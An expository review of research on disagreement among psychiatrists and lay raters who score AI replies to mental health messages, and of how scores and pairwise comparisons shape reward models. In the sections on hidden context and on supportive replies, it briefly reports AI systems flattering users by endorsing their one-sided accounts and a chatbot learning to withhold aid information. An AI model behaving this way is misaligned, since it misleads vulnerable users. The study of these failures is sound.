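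Defenders of current practice can reply that an unstable preference still carries information. If a rater chooses V over Q three times out of four, a reward model can learn that as a weak preference for V. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the rater is weighing real considerations. They object when the rater has no preference and the 75% is luck, and when the choice depends on something a model should not learn, such as the phrasing.

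The reply is persuasive for therapy. A clinician may waver between V and Q because comfort and challenge both matter, and in that case the wavering accurately reflects a close call. However, a 75% preference for V in the pooled data can also mean that three clinicians always choose V and a fourth always chooses Q. A reward model can't distinguish these situations unless the developers ask the same people more than once.

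### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Specialists are less likely to lack an opinion. Jafari and colleagues recruited three certified psychiatrists with four to 13 years of clinical experience. The researchers wrote messages from invented users about problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and varied how severe each problem was and how openly the user described it. For example, a heavy drinker might say so outright, or only hint at it by mentioning that their after-work routine had become more elaborate. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each wrote 90 replies.

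The psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. They used a rubric, a list of criteria that describes what earns each score. They first held a 90-minute calibration session, where they went through the scales, scored practice replies and discussed where they differed. Then they worked alone and produced 8,640 scores.

| Factor | ICC, single rater | Mean, rater A | Mean, rater B | Mean, rater C |
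|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
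| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

In the rubric, 5 is the best score on every factor, so a 5 for severity of harm means no foreseeable harm. Every ICC is below 0.40, which the researchers classify as poor.

The psychiatrists also did not score the eight factors independently. Scores for the severity and the likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, which suggests that raters formed a single impression of risk and used it for both scores. Rater B seemed to treat empathy and boundaries as one quality too, with scores that correlated at 0.90, while rater C's correlated at only 0.05.

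How much the raters disagreed also depended on the model. GPT-5's replies divided the raters most on boundaries, and Grok-4's divided them most on empathy. So a developer who measures agreement on one model's replies can't assume it will be the same for another model's.

The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone and generally passed replies that could not, even if they did little therapeutic good. Rater B asked whether the reply would lead the person to seek help. B could still fail a safe reply if it was "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Rater C looked for awareness of the client's culture and openness about the limits of AI.

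Jafari and colleagues call these approaches safety-first, engagement-centred and culturally informed, and consider all three legitimate. A would probably pass all three replies to the sister message, V, Q and P. B might worry that a hurt client would read Q and leave. C might want to know what breaking with a sister means in the client's community, and might mark all three replies down because none of them mentions that an AI wrote it.

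The usual professional labels would not have predicted these differences. All three psychiatrists list cognitive behavioural therapy among their methods and describe their general orientation as at least partly "biopsychosocial". A developer who balances a panel by school of therapy could therefore still miss the differences that affect the scores.

### The dispute over boundaries

The raters agreed least on boundaries, or how clearly a reply communicates the AI system's role and limits. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a score of 2, while Rater A spread scores across 3, 4 and 5. In the interview, C explained that a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

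Jafari and colleagues conclude that this disagreement is a conflict of values about the proper role of AI, which measurement cannot resolve. Part of it may have a simpler explanation in their rubric. A score of 2 means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", which combines two separate faults. A score of 4 requires a reply to state the system's role clearly and recommend professional care when warranted. Many sensible replies recommend professional care and diagnose nothing but never mention being an AI, so they have one of the two faults listed under 2 and one of the two merits listed under 4.

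So C could give it a 2 because the disclaimer was missing, and A could give it a 4 because it referred the user to a professional. They disagree about how to read the criterion as well as about values. The researchers could have asked separately whether the reply states that it comes from an AI, whether it diagnoses the user, and whether it recommends a professional. The psychiatrists would presumably have agreed on most of the answers. They might still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but a system's developers could decide that single question openly.

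Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, where they tested a rubric for conversations in which a user may be at risk of suicide. The rubric classes a chatbot's failure to mention that it is an AI as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm. A clinician with C's convictions could apply that rule correctly while thinking it too lenient. The clinicians' scores would then agree because they had all applied the same rule, even though they still disagreed about how serious the failure was.

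### What the raters could not see

All three psychiatrists described difficulties with judging a single reply to a stranger. Rater B had to picture who would receive it, and said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." With the sister message, one rater may picture a sister who is ill and another a sister who bullies the client. They would then disagree about Q even if they had the same idea of good care.

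When raters disagree because they picture different clients, it is easy to mistake this for a difference in values. A rater who always pictures the same kind of client will give stable scores, so repeating or rewording the question won't reveal this assumption. A better test would be to give all the raters the same background about the client and check whether their scores move closer together. Jafari and colleagues did not try this, so we can't tell from their data how much of the disagreement would remain if the raters knew more about the client.

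Missing information may even explain part of C's strictness. C pointed out that nobody knows how isolated the user is, whom they might consult, or what help they can get, and thought a system with so little information should say so. C might well be less strict if the system had already been told that the user had a therapist and a supportive family.

The raters could not see later effects either. Rater A said, for example, that a reply telling someone they are doing fine may feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. Rater C often thought of harm in terms of missed opportunities to direct someone to appropriate help, and found it hard to say how damaging those were. Rater A also doubted that psychiatrists were in a position to set an extremely high standard for AI, since by A's account psychiatrists are only 54% accurate at predicting suicide risk.

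### How far the evidence goes

The interviews help make sense of the disagreement, but three people, one for each approach, are too few to show that clinical approach caused it. A convincing test would have to show that several safety-first psychiatrists agreed with one another more than with their engagement-centred colleagues. The researchers also conducted the interviews after the scoring, to look for explanations of patterns in the scores, and people can give good reasons for judgements they reached in some other way.

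None of the psychiatrists scored a reply twice, so we can't tell from the study how consistent each of them was. Checking would have taken little extra work, since Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating only 5% to 8% of the items, which here means 18 to 29 replies. Without those repeats, some seemingly principled disagreement may reflect opinions the psychiatrists formed on the spot. This could account for much of the disagreement on relevance or active listening, but it is not a plausible explanation for C's 332 identical scores on boundaries, which clearly follow a rule.

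*Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), an article from Stanford HAI, the university institute that partly funded the study, reports that the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference. The audience split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, so it is unlikely that the three raters were simply an odd group. But the poll was informal, and an even split does not show which of the possible causes produced it.

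The paper's interpretation of rater C's harm scores appears to be backwards. Under its rubric, high scores on the two harm factors mean little or no harm, and C gave the highest scores on both. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that C saw the replies as more harmful than the other two raters did. They present it as part of a coherent approach, since C also found the replies less adequate as therapy. Either C considered the replies safer than the others did, which calls for a different account of C's approach, or C used the scale the wrong way round, which would be a measurement error of the kind they argue against.

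Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which the paper describes as systematic disagreement worse than chance. As evidence, it notes that rater C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that rater A gave a 4. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, so C was consistently strict, almost regardless of how A scored a reply.

Alpha can fall below zero just because one rater is stricter than the others. It compares the gaps between scores for the same reply with the gaps between scores drawn at random from the whole pool. A random draw will sometimes pair two of C's scores, which are nearly always both 2, but within a reply, C's score can only be compared with A's or B's. A constant difference between raters can therefore make scores for the same reply look further apart than random pairs. A similar pattern appeared in clinical experts' ratings in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert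 Review (CLEVER)*, where one set of scores had an ICC of −0.095 for absolute agreement but 0.143 for consistency.

Developers could correct for consistent differences in strictness by adjusting each rater's scores to a common average. For boundaries, the published averages and score counts imply that this would raise the ICC from 0.087 to very roughly 0.2 or 0.3, which is still poor. C gave nearly every reply the same score, and the adjustment can't recover distinctions that C didn't make. It would help even less with active listening, where the raters' averages were only 0.4 points apart and the ICC was still below 0.30. So strictness explains the most dramatic figure in the study, but not why reliability was generally low.

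Whether a rater's strictness matters depends on how the scores are used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a study of how people rate photographs, explains that constant differences between raters do little damage when the purpose is to pick out the highest and lowest items, but they matter when an item has to pass a fixed mark. A developer can therefore largely ignore how strict each psychiatrist is when training on rankings, but not when blocking every reply with a safety score below 3, because whether users see a reply would then depend on which psychiatrist scored it.

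According to the paper's abstract, raters disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and self-harm. The paper's figures differ slightly, with replies that might reinforce hallucinations ranking highest. The researchers measured disagreement as the average distance of the three scores from their mean, which is 0.44 points for scores of 4, 4 and 5 and 0.67 for scores of 3, 4 and 5. It was 0.602 for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm, 0.564 for delusions and 0.461 for ADHD.

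With 36 replies in each category, the difference between hallucinations and suicidal thoughts is too small to be meaningful. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant, although the plausible range is wide, from 0.02 to 0.26. Seven of the ten most disputed replies also concerned suicide or self-harm. It is more accurate to say that the psychiatrists disagreed most about psychosis, suicide and self-harm. This is still a serious problem because bad replies on these topics can do the most damage.

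### Would more calibration help?

Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer training would make raters agree. Their psychiatrists had already calibrated for 90 minutes, and interviews suggested that they understood the task but disagreed about care. The researchers also expect that prolonged discussion would make raters conform to the group, so their scores would no longer be independent professional judgements. Settling disputes between raters also assumes that there is a correct answer, and here there may not be one.

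The 90-minute session is weak evidence that calibration fails, because sessions that short may not be enough. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, a review of how medical schools prepare examiners, describes an experiment in which some of 21 physicians attended a 90-minute workshop. Those who attended practised on recorded examinations and discussed their scores, much as the psychiatrists did. The workshop made them stricter but did not measurably improve their accuracy.

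Training raters can work much better when the criteria describe things they can observe. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, raters judged how well junior doctors taught a class, using criteria such as whether the doctors explicitly encouraged further learning. Agreement between raters (ICC) rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after training.

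*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) describes a smaller gain from clearer rules. Coders read AI advice on mental health and recorded whether it recommended each treatment, advised against it, or took a neutral or mixed position. Most of their early disagreements were between "neutral" and "recommended", so the researchers amended the rules for that distinction. In the next round, alpha rose from 0.57 to 0.61 for the full set of positions, and from 0.77 to 0.84 for the simpler question of whether the advice was against a treatment. The coders judged different replies in each round, so the new rules may not explain the whole gain. They also recorded only what the advice was, which is easier than judging whether it was good.

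Bentley and colleagues' study is a more direct challenge because it concerns suicide risk. Six experienced clinicians, working in groups of three, rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users. They used a form with 30 specific items, trained beforehand, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Their alpha was 0.77, and all three raters in a group gave the same verdict in 75% of cases. Clinicians can therefore agree about AI replies to people who may be suicidal, at least when the criteria specify in detail what a safe reply contains.

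The 0.77 may be inflated. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which developed the rubric, and the researchers acknowledge that shared training and guidelines may have raised the agreement. The conversations also ranged from best practice to potentially dangerous, and raters agree more easily when the differences are large. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between the best category and the worst, which made up 27.5% of disagreements. Under the rubric, one serious fault is enough for the worst rating, so a dispute over a single item can change the rating from best to worst.

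The worry about conformity is still reasonable, because some research teams make conformity a condition of taking part. In *Development and Evaluation of a Component Level Implementation Fidelity Rating System*, a study of a parenting programme, raters trained for 15 weeks and then had to practise until their scores matched a lead rater's with an average ICC above 0.70. One student never reached that level and contributed no ratings. Lervik and colleagues likewise kept only one of their four students. This is sensible when the lead rater represents a manual everyone accepts, but for the psychiatrists, someone would first have to decide whether A, B or C should be the lead.

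Even medical experts can disagree about whether a chatbot's answers contain errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), pairs of experts reviewed some of the same passages, and their agreement was low enough that the paper advises against treating their verdicts as canonical truth. Their agreement score, alpha, was low partly because it is sensitive to how common errors are. Still, it would be surprising if expert review worked better for empathy than for medical facts.

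Jafari and colleagues are probably right that discussion can't resolve a conflict over what good care is, but they underestimate how much of the raters' disagreement came from the rubric's wording and missing facts about the client. Researchers could help separate these causes by asking each rater for two scores, one applying the rubric as written and one giving their own judgement. If longer calibration made only the rubric scores converge, the raters would have learned the rule without changing their minds, and the second scores would still record what they thought.

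## What do scores and rankings leave out?

A clinician may think hard about the three replies to the client with the silent sister. V takes the client's side, Q questions the client's interpretation, and P proposes a message and a month's delay. If the clinician then gives V a 3 or picks Q, the training data keeps only that score or choice.

### Scores

A score merges several qualities into one number. A clinician who finds V very warm but far too agreeable may give it a 3, and another who finds it mediocre in every way may also give it a 3. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of how developers use feedback to improve text generation, notes that reducing a complex output to one score can be hard and ill-defined. Developers can ask for separate scores for warmth, safety and so on, but someone then has to decide how much each counts.

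The steps on a rating scale may not be equal. A reply scored 1 might be dangerous and a reply scored 2 only useless, while replies scored 4 and 5 might differ only in phrasing. An average treats both steps as one point, so a reply with scores of 1 and 5 gets the same average as a reply with two 3s.

Raters also use the scale differently, and the kind of difference matters. Suppose two clinicians agree that V deserves 5 for warmth and 1 for challenge, and that Q deserves 3 and 4. One puts 80% of the weight on warmth, and the other puts 80% on challenge.

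| Clinician | Score for V | Score for Q | V minus Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values warmth | 4.2 | 3.2 | +1.0 |
| Values warmth, but marks everything one point lower | 3.2 | 2.2 | +1.0 |
| Values challenge | 1.8 | 3.8 | −2.0 |

Strictness cancels when developers compare one rater's scores with each other, but a difference in values doesn't, because it changes which reply wins.

### How much one label can carry

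A written comment can carry far more information than a score or a choice between two replies. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice between two replies therefore carries at most 1 bit, and a five-point score carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Raters supply less when their answers are predictable. The psychiatrist who gave 92% of replies the same score for boundaries supplied at most about 0.55 bits per score.

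Scores might seem the better choice because two scores can be converted into a comparison, but not the reverse. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this reasoning in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on a crowd-work website. They gave each task to 100 people, who either entered a number for every item or picked the higher item in each pair. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors.

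| Task | Errors when people compared | Errors when people scored | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of images to a search | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
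| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing items was faster and more accurate than scoring them in every case, though it saved time partly because one comparison covers two items. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two things by first scoring each one in their heads, so a score is not simply a comparison with extra detail.

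Comparisons had the smallest advantage for taglines, the task most like judging a reply. Taglines and image relevance have no correct answers, so the "errors" there are disagreements between people. Seven tasks are too few to show that comparisons lose their advantage when a task is subjective, and the advantage was also small for ages, which do have correct answers. But the most impressive gains came from questions with a right answer.

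### From choices back to scores

A reward model has to put out a score, so developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model gives reply A the score r(A) and reply B the score r(B), then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The predicted probability that a rater picks A over B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. Equal scores give a 50% chance that the rater picks A, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. If raters choose A with probability p, the best-fitting lead is ln(p / (1 − p)).

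Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would change none of the probabilities. This means no particular score marks a response as "harmless" or "good enough".

The formula also estimates how much better a reply is from how consistently people choose it. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) object that people may choose a small improvement as consistently as a large one. Nearly everyone would choose a reply over the same reply with an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice, so the formula gives both improvements the same weight. They add that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two replies, so developers cannot observe how consistent the choice would be.

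### A slight preference or two camps

Suppose raters choose V over Q in 60% of comparisons. The formula gives V a lead of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

Reply V can have the same lead over reply Q whether every rater slightly prefers V or 60% of raters always pick V and 40% always pick Q. If every rater slightly prefers V, either reply is acceptable. If the raters are split, 40% of them think V is the wrong reply, and the system might do better to find out what the client needs before choosing one.

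If developers asked the same question twice, raters who each choose one reply 60% of the time would repeat their answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while raters split into two groups with fixed preferences would always repeat theirs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs of replies again after three days. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons, including 74% of those where they had first called a reply "much better" and 59% of those where they had called it "slightly better".

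The sample is small and the task was not therapy, but the result suggests that some choices are firm and others waver, and that the strength of a preference helps to tell which are which. Developers lose that information if they keep only the winning option.

### Small benefits for most, large harms for a few

Suppose that, compared with Q, V makes 70% of clients better off by 1 unit and the other 30% worse off by 10. The 30% might be people who have no other family and whose sister has been ill. If every rater knew the client's circumstances and chose the reply that would work out better, V would win 70% of the comparisons. The formula would give it a lead of ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, and training would make replies like V more common. But V would leave clients worse off by an average of 2.3 units (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3), even though no rater made a mistake.

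Scores and rankings leave out what *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls hidden context, which is anything that affects the feedback but is not given to the reward model. It can be the client's situation, the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly benefits most users but greatly harms the students who needed the money.

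They also prove that in such cases, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, a reward model trained on comparisons ranks replies in the same order as the Borda count. This voting rule ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. If V beats Q in 70% of comparisons and P in 60%, its Borda count is based on the average, 65%. The calculation ignores how much better or worse V was in each comparison.

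In Borda voting, voters can gain by misreporting their views, and this known weakness carries over to training on comparisons. A clinician who wants V to win and sees Q as its main rival could vote for P over Q in every comparison, even though they think P is the worst of the three.

A better formula would not solve the main problem. If V harmed the 30% by only 1 unit instead of 10, its average effect would be +0.4 and it would be the right reply to encourage, but the raters would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that receives only comparisons can always rank replies correctly by average benefit.

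Training on comparisons provably recovers the right order of replies if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply. It can go wrong when the benefit of one reply depends much more on the missing facts than the benefit of another. This is plausible in emotional support, where the effect of encouraging a client to cut off a sister depends heavily on what the sister has done, while the effect of suggesting that the client wait a month depends on it much less.

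The researchers found signs of the problem in a widely used dataset. Raters had chosen the more helpful reply in half of its comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but the data given to the reward model did not show which criterion they had used. When tested on prompts that trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, a reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data. But the harmlessness model did no better than chance at picking out helpful replies.

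### Would asking for strength solve this?

In principle, scores avoid the problem because a model trained to predict them learns their average, but the scale must be wide enough to reflect how severe the harm is. Suppose a rater gives Q a 3 whatever the client's circumstances. V gets a 4 in the 70% of cases where it helps slightly and a 1, the lowest score available, in the 30% where it does serious damage. V's average is then 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1, which is still higher than Q's 3.

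Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one. Money has no upper limit, and $5 is worth five times as much as $1. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five raters, who reported that naming an amount made each comparison only about 6% to 10% slower. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained only on which reply raters chose. The comparison favours the first model because only that model was trained on amounts, but it shows that the amounts were not just noise.

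The case for measuring how strong preferences are holds even when one developer with one set of values makes every comparison. The developer might compare two versions of a model on three messages. The new version phrases its replies to two everyday messages slightly better but misses a hint of suicide in the third, so it wins two of the three comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only the winners can always identify the version the developer would prefer overall.

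This method would be awkward to apply to therapy. The payments were hypothetical, and a rater would have to put a price on a stranger's relationship with a sister without knowing what the sister did. Measuring the strength of preferences also gives more influence to whoever reports the strongest feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

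### Three clinicians and no order

Sometimes there is no ranking for the reward model to learn, even if every rater is certain and consistent. Take three clinicians:

| Clinician's view | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client needs comfort first, and advice can wait | V | Q | P |
| The client's belief needs examining, and agreeing with it is the worst response | Q | P | V |
| The client needs something to do, and questions will feel like an attack | P | V | Q |

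Two of the three prefer V to Q, two prefer Q to P, and two prefer P to V. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. A reward model that gives each reply a single score can't represent it, because V would have to score above Q, Q above P, and P above V. The best fit gives all three replies the same score, which predicts a 50% chance for either reply in every comparison, when the majority's choice wins 67% of the time.

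*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences only if they contain no cycle, such as a majority preferring reply A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also proves that, with at least three raters, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of replies grows.

This second result assumes that each rater's ranking is partly random and that every possible order has some chance. Cycles can be uncommon in small sets. If three clinicians ranked V, Q and P completely at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6%, would form a cycle. Raters who share a standard should produce fewer. But a language model can write a huge number of replies to one message, and if the best of them formed a cycle, there would be no majority favourite to train the model towards.

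### When both replies are bad

A rater who only picks the better of two replies cannot report that both are bad or that both are excellent. If both replies to a suicidal client were dangerous, training on the comparison would still make the less dangerous one more likely. Scores handle this case better because a rater can give both replies a low score. A comparison also conveys little about how to improve either reply, as Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let Me Teach You*.

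Ranking replies doesn't show whether any of them is acceptable, and *PairPref* (2026) suggests how often that might matter. The study tests when assistants should apply a user's remembered preferences. Two people each marked every reply they found acceptable in 400 situations. Both found no acceptable reply in 20 of them, and at least one found none in 46. Some of these failures may come from the test materials, since the researchers had revised 112 of the situations without changing the replies.

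When reviewers must choose one of several replies, their choice doesn't show whether they found any of them acceptable. *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (Sinha, Guttal and colleagues, 2026) tested three small language models in simulated therapy conversations. At each turn, a model drafted one reply that validated the client, one that asked questions and one that offered another perspective, then chose the reply it considered best. Eight reviewers, including psychology professors and students, could keep that reply, pick one of the others, or reject them all by choosing "Neither". They chose "Neither" in 10%, 19% and 26% of cases, depending on the model.

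### Experts who cannot choose

The reviewers in Sinha and colleagues' study also faced almost the same choice as raters of the sister message, and they hardly agreed (kappa 0.02 to 0.12). They agreed little on how strongly a reply validated the client (alpha −0.01 to 0.20) and somewhat more about questioning (0.10 to 0.43).

Sinha and colleagues conclude that judging whether a therapeutic reply is appropriate is inherently subjective. Their data fit that view but don't establish it. The reviewers ranged from professors to industry practitioners, they knew nothing about the clients beyond the text, and another language model played the clients. Any of these could have lowered agreement among the reviewers.

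*Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what the format leaves out. The paper describes a system that reads transcripts of therapy sessions and writes feedback for the therapist. One version used only an assessment of the session, while the other also looked up passages in the treatment manual. Three experts compared 30 pairs of feedback and judged which in each pair was more actionable and which was clearer. Their agreement was low, with an average kappa of 0.15 for actionability and −0.02 for clarity, and they had no significant preference for either version.

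The researchers could not tell from these comparisons alone whether the experts had been choosing between two good texts or two poor ones, so they asked mental health experts to score samples of the feedback from 1 to 5.

| Quality | Without the manual | With the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| Clarity | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Usefulness | 4.20 | 4.40 |

Both versions scored well, so the experts' choices were most likely near-random because the versions were about equally good. If so, the low kappa is not a concern, because it matters little which version wins. But a developer who saw only the comparisons might have concluded that the experts were unreliable or the feedback was poor. The scores are also limited, because averages this close to the top of the scale leave little room to record further improvement.

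Raters again agreed much more when the questions were narrow. Two supervisors in the same project reached a kappa of 0.71 when checking 60 specific items, though they were assessing therapy sessions rather than written feedback.

### When scores and rankings conflict

Scores and comparisons of the same replies often give different results, which suggests that they don't measure the same underlying judgement. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested both formats on 500 pairs of replies to general requests. Crowd workers scored the replies from 1 to 7 or compared them in pairs, with ties allowed. The two formats gave the same result for only 41% of the pairs.

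That figure overstates how much the two formats conflict, because in 45% of all pairs one gave a tie and the other a winner, which can easily happen when two replies are close in quality. Still, the formats gave opposite winners in 14% of all pairs, or about a third of the roughly 42% in which both gave a winner.

Different workers gave the scores and made the comparisons, with 13 in each group, so some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between people. Only an AI rater, GPT-3.5, used both formats, on 42,000 pairs. Its scores and choices did not match in 58% of cases. The winner switched between formats in 9% of all pairs, or 38% of those where both formats gave a winner. This is evidence that the format changes the judgement, at least for an old and fairly weak model.

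The workers' explanations are consistent with this. In one example, workers who compared two replies preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored the replies one at a time marked the denser one down heavily for not following the instructions. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see two replies together. A rater who sees V and Q side by side may notice mainly that Q is less comforting, but a rater who sees Q alone may notice only that it is kind.

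Whether people judge replies by score or by comparison can even change which training method looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to select replies from the same language model. When people judged the selected replies by comparison, selecting with the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate against a rival system by 11 percentage points, and selecting with the score-trained one raised it by 5. When people judged by score, the gains were about 4 and 5 points, respectively. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate how much the system has improved.

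### What speaks for scores and rankings

Scores and rankings are cheap and quick to collect. Bansal and colleagues paid about $1,000 for 6,000 scores and comparisons, or roughly 17 cents each. Speed matters even more with clinicians, who cost much more than crowd workers. A clinician who can compare two replies in a minute might need ten to explain what is wrong with them. Developers can also train on scores and rankings without having to interpret them.

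Scores and rankings work well when one reply is plainly better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers. After the researchers excluded one person who agreed less with the rest, the other five reached an alpha of only 0.47. But in 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and another picked a winner. When two people both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Disagreements over whether a small difference is enough to pick a winner do limited damage to a reward model.

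Many safety comparisons in mental health should be of this kind. Clinicians of any approach would choose a reply that responds to a hint of suicide over one that ignores it, and a click records that choice well enough, though not how much it matters. Choosing between V and Q is harder, and the data on that choice would be more useful if raters could also mark how strongly they prefer a reply and whether either is acceptable. Marking these takes seconds, but a rater who does not know why the sister stopped calling would still be guessing.

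## Can the people seeking help supply the feedback?

The client with the silent sister may not know why she is silent either, but they know far more than any rater. They remember how she has treated them over the years, and they know whether they want her back in their life. The help is also for them, so nobody is better placed to report whether a reply was comforting. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues argue that feedback on therapeutic replies has to come from patients because the effect of a reply can be very subjective. Research on the therapeutic alliance gives this some support, since clients' ratings of the alliance predict outcomes at least as well as professionals' ratings do.

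Developers have their own reasons to ask users for feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that users' reactions are free and arrive continuously. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Meta, adds that paid raters who follow written guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use the product.

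But chatbots usually collect approval, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. A client who gives reply V a thumbs-up is reporting that it felt good to be told they owe their sister nothing. They may not find out for months whether the advice was good.

### What people notice in a supportive reply

Chi and colleagues tested whether ordinary people notice when a reply takes the user's side. They collected 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two judge models, language models used in place of human raters, then scored how strongly each reply showed nine behaviours. Three of the behaviours counted as soothing, three as reframing and three as endorsing. Both judge models scored 8,930 replies.

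The friend and the therapist were both more soothing than the model without instructions, but they differed in what else they did.

| Change from replies without instructions, in standard deviations | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

The friend's extra endorsement was mostly agreement with the user's explanation of events or judgment of other people. It rarely involved heated language, so it was hard to notice from the tone. Endorsement can be appropriate, for instance when someone has treated the user badly. The study measured how much endorsement the replies contained but did not assess whether it was deserved.

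Two clinically trained experts then scored 60 of the replies, and 94 US adults without clinical training scored 90 replies, including those 60. The table shows how well the raters agreed. The kappa is weighted, so it counts close scores as partial agreement.

| Who is compared | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with the other (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Each judge model with the experts' average (kappa) | 0.67, 0.72 | 0.71, 0.65 | 0.63, 0.65 |
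| Lay raters with one another (ICC) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

People, including the experts, agreed least about endorsement. The judge models' higher figures for endorsement don't show that they are better than the experts, because the models were compared with the experts' average, which is steadier than one expert's scores.

In 30 cases, both experts found that a reply contained a particular endorsing behaviour, and a majority of the lay raters spotted it in 18 of them (60%). When both experts found no endorsement, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. The lay raters also scored how helpful each reply was from 0 to 4. The friend averaged 2.87, the therapist 2.78 and the model without instructions 2.73. The friend and therapist differed by much less than the half-point margin that the researchers had set in advance for calling them equal.

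With 30 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Also, the lay raters judged replies to other people's posts. Someone reading a reply to their own post might be quicker to notice that it has accepted a one-sided story, since they know what they left out, or they might like the reply too much to care. Chi and colleagues did not measure what happened to people who received such replies.

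### Do therapists prefer different answers?

If lay people miss endorsement, developers might prefer to ask therapists. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, asked both groups to rate the same answers to 90 mental health questions from a public forum where licensed therapists respond. They paired a therapist's answer to each question with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The raters were 150 members of the public, about 70% of whom had been in therapy, and 23 licensed therapists. The researchers did not mention AI until the raters had finished scoring.

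Both groups rated the AI answers higher for clarity, encouragement, respect and overall appeal. The therapists also found them more acceptable from a professional perspective.

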